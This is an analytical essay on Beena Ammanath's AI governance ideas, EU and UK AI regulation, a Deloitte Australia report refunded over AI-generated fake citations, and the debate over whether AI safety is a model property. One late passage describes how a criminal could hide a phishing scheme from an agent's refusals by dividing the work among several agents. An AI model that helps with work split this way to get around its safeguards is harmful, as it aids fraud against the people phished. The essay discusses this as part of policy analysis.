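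Ammanath accepts black-box AI in music and map apps, where the stakes are lower and users can judge the results for themselves. A listener can skip a bad song and a driver can ignore a strange route, but a mortgage applicant cannot overrule the bank. Her contrast works less well for people whose work the apps recommend. A musician whose songs the system stops recommending may lose income without knowing why, and would have much the same reason as a refused borrower to want an explanation.

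## What governance does she recommend to companies and regulators?

Ammanath leaves most decisions about an AI system to the organisation that uses it, so her advice to companies is mostly about who should make those decisions and when. She advises regulators to combine general principles with rules for particular industries.

### Her procedure for companies

A company following Ammanath's procedure takes these steps for each use case:

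1. Choose the dimensions of trust that are relevant.
2. Choose a metric for each one and set an acceptable level.
3. Have business, legal and risk leaders make these decisions with the technical team.
4. Name the people who are accountable for the system.
5. Monitor the system until the company retires it.

The second step is harder than it looks, because different measures of fairness can give different results. Suppose a manufacturer wants AI to shortlist job applicants and decides that fairness is relevant. Of the 100 women and 400 men who apply, 20 women and 120 men are qualified. The tool shortlists half of the qualified people in each group, or 10 women and 60 men. It treats qualified men and women equally, but it shortlists 10% of all the women who applied and 15% of all the men. The company has to choose between these two metrics before it can set an acceptable level. The choice depends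 on employment law and on whether the company's definition of "qualified" is fair, so Ammanath is right that data scientists should not make it alone.

Monitoring matters because both the system and the law can change. Ammanath told Nevala on Pondering AI that new regulations might require a company to re-evaluate a model it already uses. Ammanath and Rowan (2026) add in their Fortune article, *The hidden ROI of AI*, that a pilot can succeed with a small team and clean data and then have trouble with the unusual cases that come with wider use. They want companies to set up governance before expanding a pilot and to include AI oversight in employees' performance reviews.

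Ammanath also recommends a steering committee, which fits her view that one consistent regime should cover all of a company's AI. But she doesn't think a committee can notice everything, because employees in every department buy and use AI tools. She told Protocol that companies already give new staff integrity training and could add their AI principles to it, once the board and senior executives have agreed on them. An intern comparing AI tools should know what to ask the vendor and whom to call if the answers aren't good enough.

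Ammanath's other supporting measure is to include a section on risk in every project plan, alongside the usual one on expected return. It would cover how the system could go wrong, whom it could leave behind and what its vulnerabilities are. She calls this "the bare minimum". She told Nevala that the project team is best placed to answer these questions, since it knows what it is building.

### Why ask at the first idea?

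Ammanath wants a company to ask these questions when someone first proposes a system. One of her stories, about a plan to mine employees' email and social media, shows why. The finished model could pass tests for accuracy, security and equal treatment of different groups of employees, but the objection is to the employer reading the messages at all. By the time the team had a prototype to test, it would already have read some of them and spent money on the project, which makes people reluctant to cancel it.

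On Pondering AI, Ammanath said that a company should ask at the start how a project could go wrong, and then keep asking whether the ethical implications have changed as more people use the system. An early check alone would not have been enough for the jet engine project, where the team discovered the pilots' habits only partway through.

### Vendors and agents

On the AI-First Podcast, Ammanath said that governance can't stop at the initial approval of a product, because the vendor may later put a different model inside it. She wants the contract to settle whether the new model arrives automatically or the company can test it first. She also asked who would be accountable if something went wrong: the vendor that upgraded the model, the company that put it to a use the vendor had not considered, or the chief information officer who approved the purchase. She left the question open, saying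 that "it just gets complicated".

Ammanath's principle that trust doesn't transfer automatically applies when a vendor changes a model that a company uses. The company's tests of the old model are weak evidence about the new one. To repeat them, the company needs advance notice of the change and, ideally, the right to keep the old version until it has finished testing. A contract could also make the vendor responsible for changes it did not announce and the company responsible for uses it did not disclose.

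Agents are harder to control than systems with one narrow job. Ammanath gave the example of a Deloitte report whose authors have digital avatars that readers can question. Deloitte restricted the avatars to the report, so if a reader asks about the weather, they reply that they don't know. That restriction works because the avatars only have to discuss one document. An agent that arranges business travel has to deal with websites, prices and payments, and its developers cannot list every situation in advance.

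For such agents, she suggests that managers start with the processes they use for staff, such as training and performance reviews, and adapt these as they learn. Managers might even put an agent on a "performance improvement plan" or retire it. This advice is odd because, in the same interview, she objected to comparing AI with a growing child. The comparison with staff is a useful reminder to keep checking an agent's work, but it misleads about accountability, which her own framework assigns to people.

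### Who decides?

The leaders who set the acceptable level all work for the company, but the people its system harms may not. A manufacturer that wrongly rejects a good applicant loses little if it has plenty of others, but the applicant loses a job. A committee could follow Ammanath's procedure conscientiously and still choose a level that suits the company much better than the applicants.

Ammanath has partial answers to this. Her project check includes the question of whom the system will leave behind, which at least makes the team think about outsiders. She also founded a non-profit, Humans For AI, to bring people of different genders, races, cultures and educational backgrounds into AI work. A more varied team would probably notice more problems, but its members would still depend on the company for their pay. Ammanath and Rowan recommend independent validation "where appropriate", which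 leaves the company to decide when to use it. When a system is used to judge people, an outside review and a way to appeal would protect them better.

In 2020, Deloitte won a contract to build an AI development platform for the Pentagon, a task order that GovCon Wire said was potentially worth $106.4 million over four years. Kate Kaye, interviewing Ammanath for Protocol in 2022, asked whether anyone asks "what could go wrong?" in that kind of work. Ammanath said she did no client work herself, but teams serving clients came to her for advice, and she thought she had a request about another government client in her mailbox.

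Kaye then asked whether those teams raised the matter with the customer, especially when the customer was the Pentagon. Ammanath replied that she knew the conversation was happening and that a team could tell its client about the guardrails it planned. But she said it was hard for her to be prescriptive, because so much depended on the exact scenario that there was no single playbook.

Her answer is consistent with her argument, but if the right safeguards depend on the details of each project, outsiders who can't see those details can't tell whether the company applied any. She also didn't say what Deloitte would do if a client rejected its advice. A company can adapt its rules to each use and still record which dimensions it chose, what level it accepted and what it would refuse to build. Military secrecy might prevent Deloitte from publishing such a record, but an independent reviewer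 with clearance could read it.

### The Deloitte Australia refund

A case from 2025 shows how hard it is to make company-wide checks work. It involved Deloitte's Australian firm, which is legally separate from the American one, and nothing suggests that Ammanath was involved. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the firm to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

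The firm's report cited academic works that do not exist, including two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. According to Fortune (2025), the report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media. The department learned of the errors when a journalist contacted it in August 2025.

Letters released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show how this happened. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte's staff also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. The firm confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors, and acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The department asked Deloitte to refund the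 final instalment of A$97,587.11, and later confirmed to CFO Dive that the firm had refunded more than A$97,000. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations.

In Ammanath's terms, analysing code and completing citations are separate use cases, and the client had approved only the first. Completing citations looks like clerical work, so a steering committee might never have heard of it. The people preparing the footnotes were best placed to see the risk, which supports her case for training every employee. But the firm already had a relevant policy, which did not prevent the mistake. Someone still needed to look up each reference before the report went out. Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a full review only after an outsider had found the errors.

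### Principles, industries and platforms

In 2023, Ammanath said that regulation should start from shared principles. Industries that already have regulators would extend their rules to cover AI, while technology platforms would need more new rules. This is practical because a medical regulator already knows how to weigh a device's benefits against its risks, and a banking regulator already inspects lenders.

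Industry-specific regulation fits Ammanath's argument about use cases less well, because uses such as recruitment are common to many industries. If each industry wrote its own rules, a manufacturer and a bank could face different standards for the same screening tool, and an industry without a regulator might have no AI rules. Laws that apply to every employer, such as those against discrimination, already fill some of this gap.

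The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, follows Ammanath's argument more closely in this respect than her own proposal does. It is a single law for all industries, but it grades many risks by use. It bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires the use of AI to be disclosed in some others, and places few or no requirements on most. A summary by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists hiring, credit scoring and biometrics among the high-risk uses, along with AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. A company's recruitment tool can therefore count as high-risk while its stock forecasts do not.

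The Act sets common requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. How they apply still depends on context, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and takes a system's intended purpose into account, so someone has to decide what is appropriate for each use.

That work has taken longer than the EU planned. The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in general and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the original proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards and arrangements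 for assessing systems were ready. This partly supports Ammanath's view, since it is much easier to agree that a system must be accurate than to specify how accurate a particular kind of system must be. Because of the delay, nobody yet knows how well the high-risk rules work in practice.

The United Kingdom relies more on sector regulators. A 2023 government white paper set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. As of late 2026, the country still has no general AI law. This approach is close to the first two parts of Ammanath's proposal. It lets the medicines regulator and the financial regulator set different requirements, while general laws on equality and data protection cover uses that cross sectors, such as hiring. Its weakness is that sector regulators deal mainly with the organisations that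 use AI in their field, but a problem may originate in a model that those organisations all bought from the same developer.

### One model in every sector

General-purpose models are the hardest case for rules based on use. Suppose a language model tends to rate people with certain names as less dependable. A recruiter, a landlord and an insurer could each buy a product built on it and inherit the same bias. Each would have to discover the flaw separately, and none of them could retrain the model. A dangerous ability, such as hacking into computer networks, is even harder to control through the user, because criminals will ignore the rules. Developers therefore must have some duties that apply however the model is used.

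The EU already imposes such duties. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", according to the Commission. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and require the developer to correct problems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus left these powers in place.

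Ammanath's remarks allow for duties of this kind. She told Protocol that companies using AI tools are "equally responsible" with those that build them, which implies that developers are responsible too. The disclaimer she wants from developers would also warn the recruiter if nobody had tested the model on job applicants. But disclosure doesn't fix the flaw or restrain someone who wants to misuse the model.

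Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), offer a stronger defence of judging AI by its context. They point out that a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link, can look exactly like an ordinary work email. The malicious part is the page behind the link, and a model that writes only the email has no access to it. To be sure of never helping a phisher, the model would have to refuse to write any emails. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming mail.

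This argument does not fully cover the biased model. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are writing mainly about misuse, and that their reasoning applies less strongly to problems such as bias. They also accept a few exceptions for misuse. For instance, a model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, because that is harmful however it is used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but argues that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use.

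The phishing example is also weaker when the AI is an agent. A criminal might ask an agent to write the email, build a fake login page and collect the passwords. Those requests would reveal the whole scheme, so the developer could reasonably train the agent to refuse. The criminal could still hide the purpose by dividing the work among several agents, so defences outside the model would still be necessary.

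Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations also give developers a role. They want whoever hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, and they say developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful uses. But they doubt that developers will search hard for dangers they can't fix, since finding one would mean admitting they had knowingly released a dangerous product. So they want independent groups to lead the search for dangerous abilities.

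The same doubt applies to the disclosures Ammanath asks for, because a developer can truthfully list its tests but leave out the awkward ones. The EU's power to examine models directly partly remedies this, if the AI Office has enough staff to use it. Lawfare cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain found that the office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate, and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.
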